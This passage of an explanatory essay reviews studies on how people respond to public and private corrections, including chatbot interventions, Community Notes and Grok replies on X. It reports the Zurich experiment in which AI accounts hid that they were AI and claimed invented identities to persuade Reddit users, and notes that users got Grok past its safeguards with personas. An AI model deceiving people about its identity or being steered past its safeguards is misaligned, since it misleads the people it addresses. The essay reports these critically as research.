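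The private messages also came from accounts that the recipients had chosen to follow, while the corrections came from a stranger or from someone who had followed the recipient the day before. The private message was friendly and gave people a chance to show off their judgement. Pennycook and colleagues chose a subtle reminder partly because they expected it to avoid reactance. Dana might not mind a cooking account asking her about a headline, but she might object to a private message from the same account about her crime statistic.

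### Who answers a correction

Most people ignore corrections, and Martel and colleagues studied what makes them respond. In the public correction experiment, they randomly varied whether the correcting account belonged to a Democrat or a Republican, and whether it had followed the user and liked three of their tweets the day before. They counted it as a response if the user replied to the correction, liked it, retweeted it or deleted the original tweet.

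When the correcting account belonged to the user's own party, following the user first raised the response rate by 6.6 percentage points. Most of the extra responses were hostile. Replies that resisted the correction rose by 5.2 points, while positive responses rose by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points. The two increases didn't differ significantly from each other, so following the user first may have encouraged both kinds of response.

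Without prior contact, sharing a party made almost no difference (0.3 points), but the estimate was imprecise and consistent with an effect of about 6 points in either direction. The overall effect of prior contact was similar, at 5.3 points, after a statistical adjustment for users whom corrections from opposing accounts never reached.

In follow-up surveys, people with Twitter accounts imagined receiving a public correction. Across two surveys with 1,756 participants in total, prior contact with the corrector raised the proportion who said they would reply by 9.3 percentage points, and sharing a party raised it by 5.1 points. Both effects were statistically significant. Party therefore probably matters a little, and the field experiment was too small to detect it. In both the field experiment and the first survey, prior contact seemed to help among the most partisan quarter of people only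 when the corrector shared their party. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result is only suggestive.

A survey of 1,606 people suggests that much of this is ordinary politeness. People felt about 0.6 points more obliged, on a seven-point scale, to answer someone who had followed them, and this was just as true when the reply only recommended another article.

If Marcus follows Dana and has liked her posts, she may feel she owes him an answer when he tags Grok, and she may well argue. She has no such relationship with Grok, so she could ignore it without seeming rude. Public corrections might therefore get more replies because of the relationship between the two users, which would make the number of replies a poor sign of whether a correction had worked.

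### Private chatbots for people who post abuse

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested private AI conversations with people who hadn't sought out a study. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities and invited users to chat if a moderator had removed one of their comments and a widely used classifier also rated it as toxic. They randomly assigned those who accepted to either talk with a chatbot or join a control group that didn't chat. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later on GPT-4. Participants were not paid.

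Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 (about 12%) agreed to participate. This low rate matters for private correction in general, because people can decline a private conversation they don't want, as most did here.

The experiment ran in two waves. In the first, from August to December 2023, the invitation mentioned the offending comment, and the chatbot opened by quoting it and asking "Why do you think you wrote that?" Different versions of the chatbot told stories about the harm abuse does, appealed to the community's rules, or had no set style. Many users became defensive or found the chatbot condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

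For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and told it not to dwell on particular comments. It asked what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the user had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

| | First wave: about the removed comment | Second wave: about online behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
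| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The confrontational approach drew more people into conversation, but those conversations were more hostile, much as prior contact on Twitter brought more responses that were mainly hostile. People weren't randomly assigned to the two waves, and the smaller group who accepted the milder invitation may have been calmer to begin with. Still, the hostility in the first wave shows that a machine can put people on the defensive in private just by raising something they said.

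Behaviour didn't measurably change in either wave. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, people assigned a chatbot were about as toxic as the control group, posted about as often, and were about as likely to have another comment removed. In the second wave, Reddit suspended a similar proportion of both groups. Some participants told the chatbot they wanted to do better, but people who had reflective conversations improved no more than anyone else.

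The result does not rule out a small benefit. Some people in the chatbot groups never answered the chatbot's first question, and half the conversations had three messages or fewer from each side. By a rough calculation, even the larger second wave could have missed an improvement smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Foote and colleagues also found that the most toxic users tended to have the most hostile conversations, so the people who responded well may have had little room to improve.

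This result is compatible with the large effects of private conversations on conspiracy beliefs, because those studies asked paid volunteers what they believed, while this one observed what unpaid users did. Many of the Reddit users already knew that their comments were abusive, so the chatbot had no false belief to correct. Foote and colleagues had expected private conversations to work better than public replies, but their study had no public-reply group for comparison.

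This was the most ethically careful of the field experiments. A university review board approved it, the moderators gave permission, and the researchers disclosed in the invitation that the sender was a bot and the conversation was part of a study.

### Public replies written by an LLM

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on counterspeech, or replies that challenge hateful posts, with 2,664 X users who had posted hate speech. Some users received a public reply that an LLM had written to fit their post, some received a stock message, and a control group received nothing. The replies either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of abusive behaviour online. The researchers then checked whether users deleted the post and whether their later posts were less hateful.

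The stock warning reduced hate speech, but the LLM-written replies didn't, and some results suggested that they increased it. "Backfire" in the title refers to this increase in hateful behaviour, not to hardened beliefs, which the experiment didn't measure. The X users had not volunteered for research, which raises the same questions about consent as the Twitter experiments.

In private conversations about conspiracy theories, tailored arguments were what persuaded people, but the tailored replies here were public and failed. This is better evidence that LLM-written replies can fail in public than that they fail because they are public, since the two settings also differed in other ways. The private conversations gave evidence against a factual claim, and a slur usually isn't one. A warning about consequences can also deter people without persuading them of anything.

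#### The undisclosed comments on r/changemyview

A disputed experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich seemed to find the opposite. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. Some of the AI comments drew on another LLM's guesses about the poster's age, gender, location and politics. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate.

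Even taken at face value, this is weak evidence about public correction. The people who posted had asked to be challenged, and the community admires those who change their minds, so conceding in public does little harm to their reputation and may improve it. Dana and her followers have no such understanding. A delta is also a public statement, and the researchers had no confidential measure of belief to check it against. The human rate came from ordinary use of the forum, not from a randomly assigned comparison group.

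The experiment's ethics drew more attention than its results. Unlike Grok, which replies from an account known to be an AI, these accounts didn't reveal that they were AI. This broke the community's rules. Some of the accounts also claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators learned about the experiment only after it was over. They complained to the university, and in April 2025 they told the community about the experiment and the university's response. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

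### No direct test of public against private AI correction

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned the same AI correction to public or private delivery. The field experiments varied the wording, the sender's party, prior contact and the chatbot's style, but each one used only public or only private messages.

A direct test would be feasible, though it would need a fair number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

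$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each. Suppose belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. If an audience changed the effect of a correction by 5 points, then *d* is 0.2 and each group needs about 400 people. A 2-point difference would take 2,500 per group. Effects on retweets as small as those on Twitter could require many more.

Outside researchers would struggle to send public and private corrections to the same kind of person, because Twitter shut down the accounts that sent public corrections and allowed private messages only to followers. X could do it far more easily, because it controls where Grok's answers appear. Researchers could also copy the Reddit experiment and ask for consent before assigning anyone to a group, which would let them survey people's beliefs confidentially. But they would then be studying only the minority who agree to be corrected, which may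 not include people like Dana.

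## Public and hidden Community Notes compared

X's Community Notes system provides a natural experiment on public correction. Users write notes correcting other people's posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Some posts therefore have a public note, while similar posts have one that hardly anyone can see. Authors delete their posts more often when the note is public. However, X apparently doesn't tell authors about the hidden notes. If so, the comparison is between public correction and almost no correction, which makes it weak evidence that an audience makes corrections more effective.

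### How X decides which notes to display

Suppose a Community Notes contributor sees Dana's crime statistic and writes a short note linking to the police figures. At first only other contributors can see the note, and they rate how helpful it is. According to Mohammadi et al. (2026), the Community Notes algorithm uses contributors' past ratings to place them along a spectrum of opinion, and a note becomes public only if contributors with opposing viewpoints support it.

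The core of the algorithm, which X publishes, predicts each rating as a sum:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note *n* by rater *u*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The term $\mu$ is how generous raters are in general, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is. The product $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating due to the match between the rater's place on the spectrum and the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, and X displays the note if this score is at least 0.40.

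As an invented example, let $\mu + i_u$ be 0.4 for everyone, and let $f_u$ be 1 for raters on one side and −1 for raters on the other. Both sides give the note with the police figures an average rating of 0.85, so its score is 0.45 and X displays it. A second note accuses Dana of spreading party propaganda. One side gives it 1.0 and the other 0.2, so its slant is 0.4 and its score is 0.2. The second note would stay hidden even if nine in ten raters came from the side that gave it 1.0, which would raise its average rating to 0.92.

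Most notes never pass this test. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found that X had displayed 10.1% of notes on posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Half of the displayed notes appeared more than 18 hours after the post.

### Why the cutoff works as an experiment

Simply comparing posts that have displayed notes with posts that have hidden ones would be unfair. High-scoring notes are probably attached to posts that are more obviously wrong, and authors might delete more of those anyway. Researchers deal with this by looking only at what happens around the score of 0.40, a method called regression discontinuity. These figures are invented:

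| Note's score | Is the note public? | Posts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | No | 9% |
| 0.38 | No | 10% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 16% |
| 0.44 | Yes | 17% |

On both sides of the line, the deletion rate rises by one point for every 0.02 of score. Extending the two trends to exactly 0.40 gives 11% for hidden notes and 15% for public ones, so making a note public raises deletion by 4 points. A comparison of the plain averages would have given 7 points, because it would also have counted the steady rise. In symbols, with *s* for the score and *D* equal to 1 if the author deletes the post, the effect is

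$$\lim_{s \downarrow 0.40} E[D \mid s] \;-\; \lim_{s \uparrow 0.40} E[D \mid s].$$

The method assumes that posts whose notes score 0.399 and 0.401 are alike except that only the second note is public. This is plausible because Dana can't fine-tune a score that depends on strangers' rating histories, but it would fail if X also punished authors at the same cutoff. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, the later version of their study, and found no jump in suspended or protected posts at 0.40. They also left out notes that scored 0.39, because X recalculates scores and some of those notes might have been public for a while.

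The estimate applies only to borderline notes. Authors may respond differently to a note that nearly every rater supports.

### How many more authors delete their posts

Gao, Zhang and Rui (2025), in *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, used this method to study deletions. Levitt's *Study* (2024) reports that buying enough access to X's interface would have cost too much, so the team downloaded the public file of notes every day and built a tool that detected which posts had disappeared since the day before. An early version of the analysis covered 89,076 posts from the summer of 2024. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, the final analysis covered 264,600 posts from June to August 2024 and January to February 2025. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public, and the effect appeared in both periods.

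Public notes also led to faster deletion. Among the posts that authors eventually deleted, the sooner a post received a public note, the sooner its author deleted it. Verified users were particularly quick to delete theirs.

Chuai and colleagues' estimate looks three times as large. In the 2024 version, a public note raised the odds of deletion by 103.4%. The 2026 version lowered this to 94.3%, with a plausible range of 61% to 134%. But odds aren't probabilities. If *p* is the probability that an author deletes a post, the odds are

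$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The 2024 version also gives raw deletion rates of 17.3% for posts with a public note and 9.8% for posts with only hidden notes, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Posts with a public note were 77% more likely to be deleted, and their odds of deletion were 93% higher (0.209 versus 0.109). Reading "93% higher odds" as "93% more likely" would therefore overestimate the effect.

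Converting odds to probability narrows the gap between the two studies but doesn't close it. If the chance of deletion starts at 9.8%, 94.3% higher odds raise it to about 17.4%, a 78% increase compared with the other study's 32%. The two estimates would match only if authors deleted about half of all posts with hidden notes. The studies also covered different periods, and Gao and colleagues followed posts for weeks, while Chuai and colleagues counted the posts that were gone when they collected their data, without knowing when each was deleted. Any of these differences might explain the rest of the gap. Public notes clearly lead to more deletions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

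### Whether reputation explains the deletions

The abstract of *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* attributes the effect mainly to post authors' concern for their reputation and the social pressure they perceive. In a 2026 press release of the same title from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, Gao argues that public corrections give people more reason to remove misinformation.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing two kinds of audience. Gao and colleagues call the people who engaged with a post its "observed influence", and the people who might have seen it, such as the author's followers, its "presumed influence". Observed influence drove deletions much more than presumed influence did. Someone with 300 followers, 200 of whom liked a post, should be more likely to delete it than someone with 100,000 followers and three likes. The audience that people can see in their notifications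 seems to matter more to them than the one they imagine.

Engagement could instead matter because an author whose post gets many replies opens the app more often and is more likely to notice the note. Verified users may also check X more often than others. Money could also play a part, because Elon Musk announced in October 2023 that noted posts would no longer earn a share of advertising revenue, which gave users in the revenue programme less reason to keep them up.

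Authors who fear that a note will lose them followers seem to be mostly wrong. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) tracked daily follower counts over 21 days and found that a note caused no meaningful decline, so an author watching the count over that period would see little reason to regret leaving a noted post up. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Approach Tackling Misinformation Affect Audience Engagement?*, found that engagement with noted authors rose in the short term and fell in the long term. Neither result rules out damage to an author's reputation, because people can keep following someone they trust less.

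### Whether authors know about a hidden note

The study does not appear to compare public and private correction directly, because X does not seem to send hidden notes to the people who wrote the posts, although the University of Rochester's summary calls them "private notes". In a National Press Club interview (2026), Rui explains that only participants in the programme can see a new note. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reports that X alerts the people who wrote the posts once a note has been live for at least six hours, and mentions no earlier alert.

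An author who was a Community Notes contributor could still find a hidden note. According to the Community Notes documentation, contributors see a prompt on posts with proposed notes, sometimes with a preview. But most authors in the hidden group probably didn't know that anyone had corrected them.

Write $D$ for the proportion of authors who delete their posts. What the cutoff studies estimate is the left side of this equation:

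$$D_{\text{public}} - D_{\text{none}} = (D_{\text{public}} - D_{\text{private}}) + (D_{\text{private}} - D_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the audience, and the second is the effect of being corrected at all. As in the Twitter experiments, the figure for private correction is missing. If private messages led as many authors to delete their posts as public notes do, the audience would have no additional effect on deletions.

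The evidence about engagement suggests that the audience plays some role, but Dana might also delete her post simply because the note gave her the police figures. A public note also shows that people who usually disagree with each other found it helpful, and she could find that convincing without feeling embarrassed.

X could settle the matter by choosing posts whose hidden notes scored just under 0.40 and privately sending the notes to a random half of the posts' authors. It already has most of the tools to do this, since Musk announced a feature in July 2026 that sends people a chat message when a post they interacted with later receives a note.

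### What a deletion leaves open

Rui told the University of Rochester that retracting a post is "like admitting their mistakes", which is hard for anyone. But deleting a post on X is less demanding, because the note disappears with the post and the author doesn't have to explain anything. Dana could avoid both the correction and the apology this way without changing her mind. From Goffman's theory, we would expect deletion to be popular, since it ends the awkwardness with little loss of face.

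Authors who disagree with a note can also ask X for additional review. Those who do presumably still believe the post, or at least want others to. Comparing these requests with deletions would give a slightly better idea of what authors think.

### What noted authors post afterwards

Users who have learned to be more careful should post fewer misleading things in the following weeks. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* tested this with 19,854 accounts and almost 12 million posts. The researchers compared users whose posts got a public note with users whose similar posts had notes that stayed hidden, and tracked both groups for four weeks before and after the note appeared. For a hidden note, they assumed it would have taken as long to appear as the public note on the matching post.

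The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Imagine that authors with public notes go from 20 posts a week to 22, while authors with hidden notes go from 20 to 21. The first group grew by 10% and the second by 5%, so the estimated effect is

$$\frac{22/20}{21/20} - 1 \approx 4.8\%.$$

As in the Twitter experiments, events that affect both groups equally cancel out. The method assumes that without the public notes, the two groups would have changed at the same rate. Their posting followed similar trends in the weeks before, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

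After a first public note, the number of posts changed by −0.1% (plausible range −2.7% to 2.6%). To count misleading posts, the researchers had the language model GPT-5.4 mini score each post from the four days on either side of the note. The number of misleading posts rose by 3.8% (range −0.7% to 8.4%), which was not statistically significant. Misleading posts may therefore have increased slightly, but any decrease was probably very small, at least over those few days. Later notes had no detectable effect on how much people posted either, even for accounts that had already received five or more.

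The change in posting did not differ detectably between authors who deleted the noted post and those who kept it (*p* = .45), which is another reason not to treat deletion as a sign of reform.

#### The most misleading accounts

The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had scored as most misleading posted 10.2% more after a public note (range 3.6% to 17.2%). The other accounts showed no significant change.

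Subgroup results deserve suspicion because testing many subgroups can produce significant results by chance. The team tested 14 characteristics of accounts and their posts, including follower numbers and political leaning. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 51% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. But the difference between the most misleading quarter and everyone else remained significant after adjustment for all 14 tests (*p* = .022), and a second statistical method also showed an increase, of about 2.5 posts a week.

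The evidence that posting increased is therefore fairly solid, but the cause is less clear. The researchers suggest that these authors may dismiss the note or feel that it threatens their reputation or identity. Alternatively, an account going through a busy spell might both post more and receive more public notes. The label "most misleading" is also based on only four days of posts before the note.

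The evidence that these accounts posted more misleading content is weaker. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3% over four weeks, but the increase was no longer significant after adjustment for six related comparisons (*p* = .08 or .14, depending on the method). The proportion of their posts that were misleading didn't rise, so they seem mainly to have posted more overall. Misleading posts that were neither political nor very toxic rose by 11.9%, and this increase remained significant after adjustment. Perhaps the accounts moved to subjects that contributors watch less closely, but they may simply have posted more of what they usually posted.

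These findings add to the 2021 experiment with public replies on Twitter, which found a slight decline in the quality of what corrected users retweeted but no change in what they wrote. The notes study didn't examine reposts, and an average over all users could easily have masked an increase among the most misleading accounts. As with deletion, though, the comparison group had only hidden notes, so we can't tell whether the same accounts would have posted more after a private correction.

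### How onlookers respond

Chuai and colleagues estimate that onlookers repost a post 61.2% less after it receives a public note. The reduction was almost identical among left-leaning and right-leaning users, but somewhat larger among people who had never interacted with the author (68%) than among those who had (59%). This difference is consistent with people sharing partly out of loyalty to the author.

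Because notes arrive late, they prevented only 14.9% of the reposts that noted posts would otherwise have received in their first 36 hours. The typical post collected half of those reposts in about six hours. Much of Dana's audience would have seen the post before a note appeared.

*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review of the research, reports that displaying a note leads users to post more negative, angry and disgusted replies to the misleading post. This moral outrage comes from onlookers rather than the post's author, but it means that even a politely worded note can expose Dana to a lot of rudeness. When Rui's interviewer asked him about emotional backlash and outrage, he said his team hadn't observed any examples, but the team was studying deletions.

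Angry replies might be one reason that authors delete noted posts, but they don't seem to explain how authors post later. In the study of 19,854 accounts, later posting did not differ significantly between authors who faced rising outrage in replies during the six-hour period around a note's appearance and authors who didn't (*p* = .50).

### Notes written by AI

People wrote most or all of the notes in the deletion studies, but AI systems can now write them too. X lets developers enrol AI note writers, which can search for eligible posts and propose notes on them. Human raters still decide whether the public sees those notes.

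*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a report from the American think tank R Street, compared AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. Most notes of either kind never get enough ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded.

Dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives the share of notes that reached a verdict, about 20% for AI notes and 13% for human ones. AI notes were about 1.6 times as likely to reach a verdict and 1.3 times as likely to be displayed once they had one, which together account for the doubled display rate. More than half of the AI's advantage came from reaching a verdict more often. AI writers may have picked posts that attract more attention or contain clearer errors, so the figures don't show that an AI would write a better note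 than a human about the same post.

X displays a note only if people with opposing viewpoints support it, so the AI notes it displayed must have appealed to both sides to some extent, though not necessarily equally. With the same invented numbers as before, X would display a note with a score of 0.42 and a slant of 0.15, even though one side would give it an average rating of 0.97 and the other 0.67. To find out whether AI notes lean one way, researchers would have to compare the slants of AI and human notes on similar posts, because overall display rates don't measure slant.

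#### Whether crowd approval hides the machine

Displayed notes appear under the heading "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". A note under that heading would look to Dana like a judgement by other users, even if an AI had written all of it. If a label named the AI, she could still see that people had approved the note.

Approval from people who usually disagree with one another could make the correction more convincing. Dana can dismiss a reply from Grok as biased, but it's harder to say that about such a mixed group. In the reputation account, approval raises the share of onlookers who believe the correction, which increases the pressure to retract.

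Approval may also make the correction more embarrassing. Deutsch and Gerard thought that people could accept a machine's answer as information without feeling social pressure, but human raters bring that pressure back. Dana would know that a group of people had looked at her claim and found the correction helpful. But nobody would have called for the correction in front of everybody, as Marcus did when he summoned Grok, so she would have no obvious opponent to argue with.

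Researchers could test whether public approval or who wrote the note matters more by repeating the comparison at the 0.40 cutoff separately for AI and human notes. If deletions jumped by about the same amount for both, public approval would seem to matter more. Researchers would need to match the posts carefully, because an AI that picks easier targets would also be correcting post authors who have less reason to resist.

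## What happens when users call Grok into a public thread

When a user tags Grok, it replies within minutes and, unlike a Community Note, the reply doesn't need anyone's approval. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these exchanges. A typical reply reaches very few people. Grok supports the questioned post about as often as it contradicts it, and some of the tags it answers were meant as jokes at the poster's expense. The records show much less about how Grok affects the people it contradicts, because none of the researchers asked them what they believed.

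### How often people ask, and what for

Bobek and colleagues took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the first weeks in which X users could tag Grok. They used an AI model to sort the prompts by purpose. The largest group, 36.6%, asked for general information. Another 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, and 12.5% were part of a debate, such as those asking who was right. About 80% of the prompts were replies in an existing thread.

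Most users (76.8%) tagged Grok only once. Those who came back used it more for debate (18.6% of their prompts, compared with 10.3% for one-time users) and less for verification. Some of them may have valued Grok more for help in arguments than for checking facts. But the sample covers less than three months of a new feature, when many people were probably just trying it out.

From February to September 2025, users asked Grok or Perplexity to check something in English about 1.56 million times, according to the September 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, which Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*. Earlier versions gave different totals. Wack and Warren drew a 10% sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with one of four phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies about 8,100 such requests a day. By October 2026,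 X was limiting Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times, so users who don't pay might get no answer.

### Who sees the answer

Grok's median response time was 2.68 minutes in the 2025 sample and 59 seconds in the 2026 one. But half of the verification requests in 2025 arrived more than six hours after the post, by which time many of its readers would have moved on.

The median reply was shown 44 times and got no likes, reposts or replies. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may therefore work more like a private resource than a public intervention. This seems right for onlookers. The posts people question are often popular, and the median post in Wack and Warren's sample had about 4,400 likes. Even if 44 different people saw a reply, that would be 1% of the number who liked such a post.

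Grok's public reply is less convincing to the person it corrects. When Marcus tags Grok under Dana's post, X will usually notify her, and she learns that she was contradicted where her followers could see it. She may also notice that nobody has liked Grok's reply. Gao and colleagues found that users' decisions to delete posts with Community Notes depended more on the engagement they could see than on their potential audience. If the same applies here, a typical Grok reply puts much less pressure on Dana to retract than a Community Note does.

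A few replies get far more attention. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads from March to October 2025, and Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes. That average is compatible with a median of zero if a handful of replies get nearly all the likes. The median also comes from a different sample, so some of the gap may come from how the researchers found the threads.

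Within the same thread, Grok's posts got an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than other users' comments. Migliarini and colleagues think people are reluctant to engage socially with an account that has a neutral tone and no identity. This could help Dana, since a correction that draws fewer replies is less likely to start a pile-on.

A reply's impression count also excludes people who see the reply only in a screenshot. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a user whose post compared education in two Indian states. Someone asked Grok about the post, and she shared a screenshot of Grok's favourable answer to defend herself.

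### Who asks, and whose posts they question

In a thread about early results from the study, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. The latest version still finds that Grok's requesters lean Republican and Perplexity's lean Democratic.

Posts by Republicans were about twice as likely to attract a request, and users from both parties were more likely to question them. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often. When Grok contradicts a Republican, the request may well have come from another Republican. In the 2021 Twitter experiment, corrections made people's later retweets slightly worse when they seemed to come from their own party than when they didn't. Having a political ally tag Grok could be similarly uncomfortable, although nobody has tested this.

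Users can also choose which bot checks a post. According to the February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, the two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. For 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Rewording the question can also change the answer. In the Indian case, Perplexity first gave the same answer as Grok, but its answer changed when another user changed the question, and a more detailed prompt produced a response that the comparison between the states might be misleading. If Dana doesn't like Grok's answer to Marcus, she can ask a different bot or a different question and post the answer she prefers.

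### When Grok supports the author

Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that Grok clearly judged true or false, it judged 51.4% true. The table below shows its verdicts on 24,439 posts, including less definite answers. The last two columns are inferences from Goffman's ideas about face, not findings.

| Grok's verdict | Share of posts | Author's face | Requester's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40.0% | Gains public support | May look too suspicious |
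| False | 37.9% | Suffers a public contradiction | May look perceptive |
| Mixed | 20.0% | Can quote the favourable part | Can quote the unfavourable part |
| Declined | 2.1% | Little change | Little change |

So tagging Grok is a risk for Marcus as well as Dana. If he only asks whether her statistic is true, he can accept either answer gracefully. But if he calls it obvious nonsense and tags Grok to confirm that, a reply that the statistic is true corrects him instead, in front of the same readers.

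Other fact-checking systems rarely give authors this kind of support. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of verdicts in a large collection of professional fact-checks were "true". Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming the posts in the sample, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear in public. When readers doubt an accurate post, its author is therefore unlikely to get public confirmation except from an AI.

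People seem to have a fair idea of how often Grok confirms a claim. Wack and Warren had a polling company ask 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true" when users ask it to check a claim, and the median answer fell between 45% and 54%. If onlookers expect the post's author to be right about half the time, seeing someone tag Grok shouldn't by itself do much damage to her reputation.

### Tags that are not really questions

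"Is this true?" can be a sincere question or a way of calling someone a liar. Wack and Warren used Anthropic's Claude to judge whether each query was sincere, showing it the post and the tag but not Grok's answer. Claude classified 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as not asking anything. Bobek and colleagues classified far fewer prompts, 9.9%, as humour, but their figure covers every kind of prompt, not just requests to verify.

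The 24.4% may be too high. Wack and Warren's published totals imply a rate of about 14% for queries about posts that were still online and weren't replies. Insincere queries were more common when the post was a reply or had since disappeared. People may mock each other more in the middle of an argument, or authors may delete posts that attract mockery. But Claude couldn't read the posts that had disappeared, so it may have mistaken some sincere queries for insincere ones.

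Mockers seem to choose their targets selectively. By a rough calculation from the same totals, Grok rated about 38% of posts with only insincere tags as true, compared with 53% of those with sincere tags. This fits the reputation account, in which requesters pick claims they expect the AI to reject.

Migliarini and colleagues found that users could get Grok past its safeguards by giving it a persona or setting a tone for it to match. Marcus could tag Grok to find out the crime rate, or to make fun of Dana in the voice of a disappointed schoolteacher. Both replies might contain the same police figures, but only the mocking one would give Dana a good reason to be angry.

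#### Letting the bot take the blame

Calling on Grok may also protect users from personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 in which they tagged or cited Grok. The corrections concerned five contentious topics, including vaccines, election fraud, and immigration and crime. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own correction had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok.

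Fifty cases can't establish that the risk is zero. If the true rate of attacks were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent cases would be

$$(1-p)^{50},$$

which is still 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. Even so, a rate of 6% would be far below 72%.

The cause of the difference is less clear. People who tag Grok may be more polite to begin with, and a three-word question offers less to attack than a paragraph telling someone they are wrong. The study also counted only attacks on the user who made the correction, so the hostility may have moved to Grok instead of disappearing. The count would have missed an author who called Grok a propaganda machine, for example.

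Still, the result fits Goffman's idea of the go-between and Brown and Levinson's advice to soften a threatening message. It also counts against the expectation that Dana would turn on Marcus because she can't embarrass Grok. She might find it easier to insult Grok than Marcus, who may have friends in the thread to defend him.

### How often Grok is right

The September 2026 version of the study by Renault and colleagues reports better results for Grok than earlier versions did. According to Wack and Warren, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In the earlier sample of 100 posts, Grok's agreement rate was almost ten percentage points below the fact-checkers' rate.

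The fact-checkers disagreed with one another about two times in five, so matching them is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the posts were probably ambiguous, and "uncertain" leaves a lot of room for judgement. The comparison is a reasonable guide to whether Grok does about as well as a professional, but a poor guide to how often it tells an author something false.

Wack and Warren also asked Perplexity to check a sample of 600 queried posts without seeing Grok's verdicts. Where Perplexity reached a clear conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, so it judged about one in five of the posts that Grok rejected to be accurate. Either AI could be wrong, and they could also make the same mistakes, so Grok's real error rate might be higher or lower. But if it is close to one in five, many people who argue with Grok in public have valid objections.

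The replies often make it hard to find out who is right. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave only a verdict. In the private conversations about conspiracy theories, removing specific facts took away most of the AI's effect on belief. If Grok tells Dana that "reports" show a fall in crime, she can judge the claim by little except her opinion of Grok. A link to the police figures would let her check the claim, and might let her change her mind without feeling that she had given in to a chatbot.

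### What prominent users did when Grok contradicted them

News reports describe how some well-known people reacted to unwelcome answers from Grok. In May 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, posted about her Christian faith. When a user asked about it, Grok replied that whether she was "really" a Christian was subjective. It added that her faith appeared genuine to her but that critics, including religious leaders, saw a conflict between her actions and Christian values.

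Greene attacked Grok in a post quoted by PinkNews' *Marjorie Taylor Greene argues with AI chatbot* (2025), writing, "The judgement seat belongs to GOD, not you a non-human AI platform". The Daily Beast's *MTG Feuds With Musk's AI Bot Grok for Doubting Her Christian Values* also reports that she called Grok left-leaning and accused it of spreading propaganda.

This was clearly backlash but not backfire, because Grok hadn't corrected a false belief. No evidence could settle whether someone is really a Christian, and Greene knows more about her own faith than a chatbot does. The reply threatened her face, since it questioned something central to how she presents herself to voters. She may also have had little to lose by defying the bot. If most of her followers distrusted Grok or shared her view of her faith, the reputation account would predict this response.

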